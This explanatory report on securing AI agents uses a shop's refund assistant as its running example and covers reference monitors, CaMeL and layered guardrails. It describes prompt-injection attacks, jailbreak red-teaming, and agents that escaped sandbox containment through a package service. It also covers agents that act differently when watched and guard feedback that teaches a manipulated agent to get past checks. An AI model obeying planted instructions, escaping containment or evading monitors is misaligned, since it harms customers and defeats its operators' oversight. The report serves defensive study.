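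Anthropic suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, but it expects builders to keep reviewing which actions need them, partly because a second model can now judge commands, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In the shop, these actions are refunds, orders to suppliers and also order lookups, which can disclose an address. The model can safely use code to search the product catalogue or filter long delivery records, and the BrowseComp result suggests that the largest gains are in this kind of work. It can even call the refund tool from a script, as long as it can't access the payment key. The script then has to send an order number and an amount like any other request, and the harness can check both before any money moves.

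## Can limits enforced outside the model hold as models grow stronger?

A refund limit can stop working even if no one removes it, because an assistant that gains a command line may no longer need the refund tool. An authority limit lasts only if it covers every route to the same result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing the whole system on that basis, by treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules at its action boundary. This boundary is the set of interfaces through which the model can read or change anything that needs protection.

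### The model as an untrusted component

The idea of enforcing limits outside the model comes from operating systems. A phone runs apps from thousands of developers and stops each app from reading the others' files, without checking whether the developers are honest. Christodorescu and colleagues want builders to treat a model the same way and to assume nothing about how it behaves or how well it resists manipulation. The system should block a forbidden action whether the model attempts it because of a planted instruction, a mistake or a goal it picked up in training.

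Limits enforced outside the model suit a builder who changes models every few months, because the security argument doesn't depend on the old model's good behaviour and so still applies to the new one. Training still matters, since a more robust model attempts fewer forbidden actions. But according to the paper, training cannot be the only defence, because determined attackers have repeatedly broken defences that rely on a model's own judgement, first in image recognition and now in language models.

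*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the researchers tried to make an agent leak data. The attack succeeded in all five trials when the rule against leaking was only in the model's instructions, and in none of the five trials under each of two enforced policies.

The position relies on five terms from computer security.

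| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | The parts that must work correctly for the security rules to hold | The login, order and refund services, the policy, and the machines that run them |
| Reference monitor | The part that allows or refuses each requested action under a fixed policy | A checking program in front of the order and refund services |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions that its task needs | The assistant can request refunds but cannot edit the stock database |
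| Complete mediation | Every request passes through the reference monitor, and no route avoids it | Only the monitor holds the payment key |
| Information flow control | The system labels data, follows the labels as the data moves, and blocks forbidden movements | A customer's address may go to that customer and the courier only |

The reference monitor is part of the trusted computing base, and the model is outside it. The base should be small because any flaw in it can defeat the rules. It also has to withstand tampering by both the model and outsiders.

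### One refund, step by step

Suppose customer 2210 logs in and writes that the $35 kettle in order 4182 arrived broken. The message also contains a planted instruction to look up order 5090, which belongs to another customer.

1. The login service attaches the number 2210 to the conversation, and nothing in the message can change it. The system labels the message itself as untrusted.
2. The model asks for order 4182. The monitor confirms that customer 2210 owns it, and the order service returns the price and delivery date. It leaves out the address, which a refund does not require (least privilege).
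3. The planted instruction works, and the model asks for order 5090. The monitor refuses because the owner does not match. Under the paper's definition, a forbidden action that the system stops in time is not a security violation.
4. The model requests a $35 refund on order 4182. The monitor compares the amount with the price paid, any earlier refunds, the $50 limit and what remains of the daily ceiling. The request has no field for a card number, so the money can only go back to the card that paid.
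5. The monitor sends the refund to the payment company and logs it. A script that contacted the company directly would fail, because it would have no key (complete mediation).
6. The model writes a reply. Information flow control allows it to mention order 4182, since the reply goes to that order's owner, but not a fraud note that only staff may see.

The ownership check in steps 2 and 3 is easy to forget. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, notes that in the gym case the agent's permissions limited which function it could call but not whose reservation it could change. It recommends tying each action to the person behind it, the record it affects and the conditions under which it is allowed.

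Complete mediation also has to cover indirect routes. For example, when the assistant marks a parcel as lost, the warehouse sends a replacement, which a monitor that checks only refunds would miss.

Even a perfect monitor cannot determine whether the kettle is broken or stop a false promise in the reply. Christodorescu and colleagues exclude the model's errors and deceptions from their scope unless they lead to a forbidden action.

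### What eleven attacks had in common

To support their position, Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven published attacks on agent products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and Cursor, and judged which principles each product had broken.

| Principle | Attacks that broke it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
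| Protection of the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

Their written descriptions of the cases add a few violations to these totals. Some of the products already showed a permission prompt before risky actions, but the prompts did not cover every way of taking those actions.

The sample is narrow because ten of the eleven attacks come from write-ups by one security researcher, Rehberger, who also co-wrote the paper. The paper also classified the attacks in hindsight, so it shows that the principles describe these failures well, but not that a product built on them would have withstood the attacks. All eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow, which is also the one builders know least about applying to language models.

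### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the best-known attempt to put these principles into practice. CaMeL develops Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models so that the one that selects actions never processes untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which Shumailov co-wrote, describes the design. The privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

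For the shop, the program might look like this:

```
claim = quarantined_read(message, "order number, fault")
order = look_up(claim.order_number)
if claim.fault == "broken" and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    refund(order, order.price)
else:
    pass_to_staff(order, claim)
```

The shop would have to adapt CaMeL in one respect, because CaMeL trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise this trust because attackers can trick users into pasting harmful text. In the shop, the user is a stranger who may want money, so the trusted request has to be the shop's own standing instruction to handle complaints under its policy, and the system must treat the customer's message as data.

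CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining the agent to a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. A customer who falsely writes "broken" can make this program reach its refund line, but no message can make it order 500 kettles from a supplier.

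The policy checks add a second protection, because an attacker can do harm within a valid plan by supplying a bad value. For example, if a planted instruction takes over the quarantined model completely, that model might return another customer's order number. A policy requiring the order's owner to match the logged-in customer would stop the refund.

Neither protection depends on how well the quarantined model resists attack, so both should survive a change of model. But both depend on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

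### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's original completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but later tests have been less favourable.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
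|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, without CaMeL and with it, but with no data policies | Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Zhou and colleagues | CaMeL with four 2026 models on 21 AgentDojo tasks in a workplace chat system, data policies off and on | 13 to 17 tasks completed with policies off, 4 to 6 with them on |
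| Ma and colleagues | Ten defences on five models, against an attacker that adapts | CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but cost the most usefulness on four of the five models |

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the first result to the requirement that the privileged model write the plan before it sees any data. Sometimes the need for another step becomes clear only after a tool returns its answer, and CaMeL cannot add one. A strong model anticipates more of these cases, which probably explains its smaller loss.

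The second result, from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), suggests that better planning won't eliminate all of the drop in task completion, because a model cannot complete a task that the policy forbids, however good its plan is. The size of the drop applies only to these policies and this small set of tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also show why policies might be worth using despite this drawback. All four models resisted all 105 of the benchmark's standard attacks without any policy, so that test could not show a security benefit from adding one. The researchers then simulated the worst case in ELBA, their own alternative to CaMeL, by forcing the part of the agent that read a planted instruction to carry it out. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded with them.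 Completion of the users' own tasks fell from 67–76% without policies to 40–48% with them.

This is the right test for a component the builder does not trust, because it measures what happens after the model has failed. A benchmark of known attacks mostly measures whether the model fails, and its results may change as attackers improve.

ELBA lets the agent read data and then decide on further steps, but reduces its permissions according to where the data came from. With policies on, it completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, roughly twice as many as CaMeL, and took about three times as long. Cheaper designs exist too. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that two defences that restrict tool calls, Progent and ROPE, cost at most 7 percentage points. (Some of the same researchers designed ROPE.)

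CaMeL is also slower than an ordinary agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares several defences, attributes this to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds, a long wait in a customer chat. Most complaints about kettles follow the same few patterns, so the shop could save time by writing the refund program once and reusing it. That would also avoid much of the planning problem, although nobody has measured CaMeL on such a narrow job.

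### When several agents work together

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. An agent under CaMeL trusts the message that starts its work. If another agent wrote that message and included text from a web page, the first agent treats that text as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if one tool returns untrusted data.

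Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests on five models with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the two channels. The remedy lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

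It covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from a single parent. The shop's instances instead leave notes on customers' records, where any other instance can read them. The general principle that information should not become more trusted by passing from one agent to another still applies. A note saying a customer is owed $70 should carry the same label as the customer's message it came from.

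Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning that planted instructions could spread from agent to agent through email, chat and shared documents, like a computer worm.

### Three unsolved parts

Christodorescu and colleagues identify three research problems that make it hard to apply their principles to a general-purpose agent. The shop can avoid parts of each problem because its assistant does so little.

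#### Separating instructions from data

Databases once had the same weakness. Programs combined a command and a visitor's text into one string, so a visitor could type something that the database treated as a command. Prepared statements fixed this by sending the command and the text separately. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) similarly proposed giving language models separate inputs for instructions and data, and trained models to follow only the instruction input.

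The analogy does not hold inside the model, because a database processes instructions and data by different rules, while a language model processes both as one stream of tokens. Training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the data. Christodorescu and colleagues conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model, though computer security has no theorem that proves this.

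Complete separation would also make many agents less useful. A programming agent has to follow recommendations in manuals, so a rule against following anything it reads would stop it from doing its job. Separation would not prevent harm from false data either, since a false statement, such as a customer's lie about a kettle, need not contain an instruction.

#### Turning ordinary language into a correct policy

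A reference monitor needs exact rules, but people describe what they want in vague terms. "Don't share sensitive data" doesn't specify what is sensitive or who counts as an outsider. Android avoids this problem because an app's developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance. A general-purpose agent gets a new task with each request, and the permissions it needs may change during the task.

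Ideally, the formal policy would allow exactly what the original sentence allows in every possible situation. Nobody can check this directly, because the sentence is ambiguous. Usually a language model is asked to write the policy, but this puts an untrusted component's guess inside the trusted computing base. An error would be hard to notice, since the monitor would enforce a wrong rule as reliably as the right one. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another flow-control design, points out that the more expressive policy systems depend on someone writing correct and complete rules for each tool.

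Attacks also succeed most often when requests are vague. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. On an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside material determine what to do, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rates for the two more precise kinds of task were 63.9% and 43.3%. Progent, ROPE and a third defence, DRIFT, kept the success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But for many of the vaguest requests, Progent and DRIFT protected the agent partly by allowing it only to read, which also prevented it from doing the task.

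The shop's request hardly changes from day to day, so its developers can write the refund policy by hand, and the owner can decide what "repeated claims" means, for instance three in 90 days. If the owner later asks the assistant to "deal with suppliers as you see fit", the shop will face the general problem.

#### Tracking information through a model

Information flow control has two aims, which *SPA* defines separately. Confidentiality means that sensitive data should not reach anyone without authorisation to see it. Integrity means that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that require trustworthy inputs. In ordinary software, the system can follow labels from one variable to the next. A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can say which input produced which part of the answer. The only safe assumption at present is that the answer carries every input's label:

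labels(answer) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

Suppose the shop's assistant reads a customer's message, the order record and a fraud note marked "staff only". Its reply inherits the labels of all three, so the system blocks it, even if the reply says only that the refund is on its way. After a few steps, nearly everything carries nearly every label, so the labels no longer help decide what to allow. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion.

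They suggest several lines of research. One would replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much each input contributed. Another would remove an input and rerun the model to see whether its behaviour changed. A third would study the model's internal workings to find out how it used the input. Traditional systems also allow exceptions through declassification, which releases particular sensitive information, and endorsement, which accepts particular untrusted data for a stated purpose. The shop could declassify a fixed sentence such as "Your refund is on its way", which reveals nothing about the note's wording.

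The choice of sentence can still reveal information. If the assistant offers immediate refunds only to customers without a fraud note, anyone who has to wait can infer that they have one. Garby and colleagues criticise tracking schemes that follow copied data but ignore such choices. The simplest solution is for the shop to keep the fraud note from the model and let the monitor use it when deciding whether to pay.

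### Will a capable enough model find a way out?

All of this assumes that the trusted parts work. A critic can reply that they are software, which has flaws, and that models are becoming very good at finding those flaws. If so, outside limits only delay the failure. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face are the obvious evidence. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) also quotes a tester who set the model GPT 5.6-Cyber against a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate whatever runs inside it. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern model with hacking skills, because the virtual machine has too many features that could be flawed.

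Christodorescu and colleagues answer that OpenAI's containment failed because it did not follow the principles. The agents had no direct internet connection, but a shared service for fetching software packages could make outside requests for them, so mediation was incomplete. The service also let agents in separate sandboxes leave data for one another, and it gave them wider access than fetching packages required. On this account, the case supports better containment and does not show that containment is impossible.

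They also list three advantages of explicit policies. People can read a policy and see why the monitor refused a request. They can check it against a specification, which covers more than testing it against known attacks. They can also tighten it without weakening other limits, because removing a permitted action leaves every earlier prohibition in place. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a change that improves one behaviour may worsen another.

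The explanation of the OpenAI failure is convincing, but it came afterwards. Almost any escape will look like incomplete mediation once someone has found the route. Builders need to know beforehand that no route remains, but OpenAI had tested its isolation and believed it worked. According to the paper, the advantage of tightening also holds only while the enforcement software is correct. A stricter policy will not help if a model exploits a flaw in the monitor itself.

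A simple calculation shows what matters most as models improve. Suppose the model can reach k exploitable flaws in the trusted parts, and has an independent chance q of finding each one. Then:

chance of escape = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a limit has 20 flaws and a model has a 1% chance of finding each one, the model escapes 18% of the time. A stronger model with a 10% chance of finding each flaw escapes 88% of the time. With a single flaw, the two models escape 1% and 10% of the time. With no flaws, the chance of escape is zero however capable the model is, because greater skill helps a model find flaws but does not create them. We should therefore expect any limit with a reachable flaw to fail eventually, and only a trusted base small enough to get completely right can last.

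A virtual machine or a package service is a large program with many functions, whereas the shop's refund monitor might be a few hundred lines that accept an order number and an amount. Its developers can test nearly everything a model could send it, and they could also prove the code correct. Tallam and Miller recommend such a proof for CaMeL's interpreter and cite CertiKOS, an operating-system core, as evidence that proofs are feasible for complex software. But the monitor is the whole boundary only while the model has no other way to act. If the shop gives the assistant a command line, the model can also attack the operating system, and k rises sharply.

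Even a flawless boundary may allow more harm than its designers expect. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information can leak does not necessarily limit the damage, because capable agents working together can choose the most useful information to pass. For example, a single yes-or-no answer can help a burglar if it reveals whether a customer has paused deliveries for a holiday.

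Owners can also weaken the limits. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Anthropic says failures have become less likely, while the damage a failure could cause keeps growing with the model's abilities and access.

### Control or alignment?

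The remaining dispute is whether to put more effort into limits outside the model or into alignment, which means training models to pursue the right goals. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, favour outside limits, as they did in 2024, when they argued that safety is not a property of the model. They expect an extra dollar or hour to achieve more when spent on controlling agents than on alignment. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

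But they call the control of agents an unsolved problem and reject the idea, common among security practitioners, that companies need only apply 30-year-old techniques. They are only "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability. That would take new research, tools that make existing research usable, and organisations that use those tools. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, a serious concession because their view depends on companies building limits carefully.

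Many people who work on alignment expect these limits to fail eventually. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, reports that researchers did not consider confinement an ideal long-term solution, because an AI might find a flaw in it or persuade the people in charge to let it out. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the safety community responded to the 2026 incidents by expecting agents to learn to reason covertly and failures to become more common and more damaging. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve. He wants developers to fix the training that produces such behaviour, but says nobody knows how.

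That last admission weakens the case for relying on alignment instead. If nobody can yet train the behaviour away, a builder still needs limits while researchers work on the problem. The pessimists have a stronger case about the long run, at least for agents with broad access. An AI company whose agents write and run code cannot reduce their actions to a few typed requests, so its trusted base will remain large and will probably contain flaws that a later model can find. The company therefore has to care a great deal about what its models try to do. The shop, by contrast, can give its assistant three narrow tools and keep the payment key elsewhere, so a stronger model would gain little from its skill at breaking out of computers.

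## How much protection do layers of guardrails add?

Narrow tools and a separate payment key limit what the shop's assistant can do with money, but it can still make a false promise or accept a dishonest complaint about a kettle. No exact rule separates honest complaints from dishonest ones, so builders add guardrails, which read the text and judge it. They usually stack several, hoping that one will catch what another misses, but this works only if the layers miss different things.

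### Where guardrails sit

*Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 studies and sorts guardrails by what they act on and what they do. A guardrail can act on inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, or on parts of the agent such as its plans, memory and tools. The taxonomy lists 13 possible actions, including blocking, filtering, retrying and asking a person. The table applies the taxonomy to the shop.

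| Position | Example in the shop | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Screen a customer's message for planted instructions and card numbers | Block, filter, flag or rewrite the message | It has to guess what the model will do with the message |
| Between steps | Check a proposed refund, or the text that a tool returned | Block the call, ask for another attempt or pass the case to staff | Each step may look harmless alone |
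| After the model | Check the finished reply for promises outside the refund policy | Block or edit the reply, or send a standard one instead | It cannot undo a refund that the assistant has already paid |

Agents do much of their harm through tool calls, so the checks between steps matter most for them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reports an argument by Huang and colleagues that intervening before an action is often safer than filtering afterwards, because some harm is irreversible. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a simple version in which software intercepts each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback, such as a note that a customer number is missing. The agent can then revise its plan and try again, up to a set limit. This is a good way to fix honest mistakes, but the same feedback could show a manipulated agent how to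 get a bad refund through, so a shop using such an agent should allow few retries on payments.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guard model that monitors an agent's whole run. It can detect calls that look harmless individually but cause harm together. It would still miss the three refunds for the $120 coffee machine, each issued by a different instance in a separate conversation, unless it had access to all three conversations.

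### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

In any of these positions, a guardrail can use fixed rules, a learned classifier or both. A fixed rule might block every reply that contains the words "full refund" unless the refund tool has just run. It gives the same answer each time, costs almost nothing, and no clever wording can talk it round. But it catches only what its author thought of, and "we'll make sure you aren't out of pocket" makes the same promise in other words. (A rule that searches text is also much weaker than a reference monitor.)

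A learned classifier is a model trained, or simply instructed, to recognise unwanted text or actions, and it has a fair chance of catching the reworded promise. It usually produces a score, and the shop chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold stops more false promises but also more harmless replies. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that attackers who adapt to a learned detector often get past it, and that rules take a lot of human effort and generalise poorly.

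### The results of one classifier system

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The system covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

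The system's first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, which scores every exchange using almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. Both stages score the reply together with the request because a disguised answer can look harmless by itself.

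The company paid people to attack this version and three earlier ones. A serious breach is a single attack method that got harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Serious breaches found | Cost, compared with the first version | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
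| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in the computing that the classifiers need. Anthropic earlier reported that its classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the first version in the table added about the same amount, the latest adds less than 1%.

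The improvement in protection is less certain. At the first version's rate, testers would have found 3.7 breaches on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, the rewards and the guarded models also changed between versions. Even so, more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods against the third version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

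The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes justified refusals, so wrongful refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic. For a shop with 1,000 conversations a day, that would be at most one wrongly refused customer every two days.

A shop should not expect its own fraud classifier to do nearly as well, because a false claim about a kettle can match a true one word for word, while instructions for making a weapon look different from ordinary conversation.

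### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose three guardrails each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%). But suppose that 5% of attacks fall into a blind spot that all three share. Then:

share missed = s + (1 − s) × ((m − s) / (1 − s))^n

Suppose a system has three layers of guardrails, each of which misses 10% of attacks overall, and 5% of all attacks fall in a blind spot that the layers share. If the layers fail independently on the remaining attacks, the stack misses 5.01% of attacks, about fifty times the 0.1% it would miss if the layers were fully independent.

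Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot lowers the share of attacks that get through only to 5.001%. Cutting each layer's own miss rate from 10% to 6% helps just as little. If the shop receives ten attacks a day, the stack with the shared blind spot lets one through every two days, compared with one every 100 days for the independent stack. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can send every attack through it, so the 5% rate applies only while attackers don't know where the blind spot is.

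Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on 560 agent actions that a guard should block. The guards were several AI judges (language models asked for a verdict) and a layer of 174 fixed text patterns.

| Pair of guards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
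| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge therefore halved the misses, while the rules cut them by almost nine-tenths, even though the rules were less accurate than the judge when tested alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that check the same input:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

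Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Yang's figures for the two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43, so even a moderate correlation can make both layers miss together nearly five times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

A guard's score in isolation is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. When Yang added patterns for cloud computing to the rule layer, the layer alone missed a fifth fewer bad actions, but it caught no more of the ones that three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions by itself but still caught a few that the judges had missed.

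The result somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because their developers had tuned them on much of the test material. On new cases, the rules missed 53%, and their failures overlapped more with the judges'. Also, nobody in this test was trying to defeat the guards, and an attacker who knows the rules' patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on each of two small, older models, using adaptive attackers against each safeguard separately. On the main model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without protection. A guard classifier reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A different attack method beat the guard classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the effort. A vendor could truthfully describe these safeguards as a seven-layer defence, even though one layer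 provided nearly all the protection.

False alarms also add up across layers. If three guardrails each wrongly block 1% of honest customers, and they block different people, the shop turns away about 3%. Using layers that differ from one another therefore helps stop attackers but also blocks more honest users. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the full stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% they had estimated from the individual layers.

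### Why learned layers share blind spots

Learned guards often train on much the same public text with similar methods, and some share a base model. Some cases are also hard for any reader. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how it was measured. The rest doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because no measure captures difficulty perfectly.

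More capable models may have more in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers corrected for that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more often than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this increase.

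Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion at about the same time in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar designs. Buying a guard from a different company should therefore reduce shared errors only a little.

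Both studies used quiz questions and models that are now old, and models that choose the same wrong answer in an exam may not overlook the same fraud. Yang's test is closer to what guards do and confirms that AI judges fail together, but it included too few judges to show whether the problem grows with capability. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), from November, still lists as a key unanswered question whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance. The trend is a good reason to distrust a stack made only of language models, but nobody can yet quantify it for next year's guards.

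Guardrails can make errors that overlap less if they examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe, which reads the model's internal activity, with external classifiers, which read its text. They found that the errors of the probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of examples.

### Lu and Bengio's assurance architecture

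Lu and Bengio propose a broader way of combining different kinds of checks. An agent plans and proposes actions, but before it takes any consequential action, a supervisory model predicts the consequences, ordinary software checks authorisation, and other separate checks confirm the target's identity and the current conditions. The harness then permits the action, adds restrictions, asks for a new plan, refers the decision to a person or switches to a safe fallback.

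Another layer is a silent monitor, which is useful because a capable agent may behave differently when it notices that it is being watched. The monitor receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and reports to an independent person or control system. The agent cannot write to the monitor directly, but if the agent works for a shop, the copies may contain text planted by a customer, which could mislead a monitor that is itself a language model. Because the monitor does not intervene directly, it may also raise the alarm only after the shop has paid.

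The most unusual part is the supervisory model, called the Scientist AI Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. Two features are meant to let the Predictor estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own.

First, the Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. The data would record that "customer 2210 wrote that the kettle arrived broken", and the Predictor would have to estimate whether the kettle is broken. Second, training would not reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. It could forecast that a refund will please a customer, but it would not be rewarded if the refund did so.

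As a guardrail, the Predictor would compare the chance of a specified harm with and without the action:

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if the action goes ahead − log-odds of harm if it does not

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If sending a reply would raise the chance of disclosing somebody's address from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. With a threshold of 1 for that increase, the system would withhold the reply.

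The safety argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious, sustained harm would require many wrong but mutually consistent safety judgements. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. The inequality follows from its assumptions, but nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they could not by themselves establish that it is small.

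The paper also specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves testing to future work. Its guarantee does not cover prompt injection, although the design might help, since a planted instruction would enter the data as something that somebody wrote. Nor does it cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the shop's most likely problem. Many actions that each pass the threshold could still add up to serious harm, as the three coffee-machine payments did, and a builder would have to rule that out separately.

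If the Predictor worked as intended, it would have no goals, so it would neither share the unwanted goals of the agent it supervises nor cooperate with that agent, as an ordinary guard model might. This would remove one cause of shared failure, but the Predictor could still have the same gaps in knowledge as the agent, because it would learn from much of the same human writing. Lu and Bengio therefore describe the controls around it as only "partially independent". The shop could make any guard more independent by giving it evidence that neither the customer nor the assistant supplied, such as the courier's delivery scan and the payment company's record of earlier refunds.

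### A new model behind an old guard

When the shop upgrades its assistant and keeps the old guard, the number of bad actions that get through can rise even if the new model attempts fewer of them:

bad actions completed = bad actions attempted × share that the guard misses

Suppose the old model attempts 100 bad actions a month and the guard misses 10%, so 10 get through. The new model attempts 50, but presents them so plausibly that the guard misses 30%, and 15 get through.

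These numbers are invented, but the guard's miss rate could well rise as the model gets stronger. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* reports that AI judges fail most on derivations and elaborately written wrong answers, where their confident errors rose from 1.5% to 7.9% in one setting. A stronger model can write a more elaborate case for a refund it should not pay. It may also act in ways that were not covered in the guard's training.

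The old guard can also reject correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it would have answered differently. The shop's guard might block a refund that the new model correctly found was due under the small print of a warranty. After a few such cases, the shop will be tempted to loosen the guard, just when the assistant's mistakes have become harder for its owners to notice.

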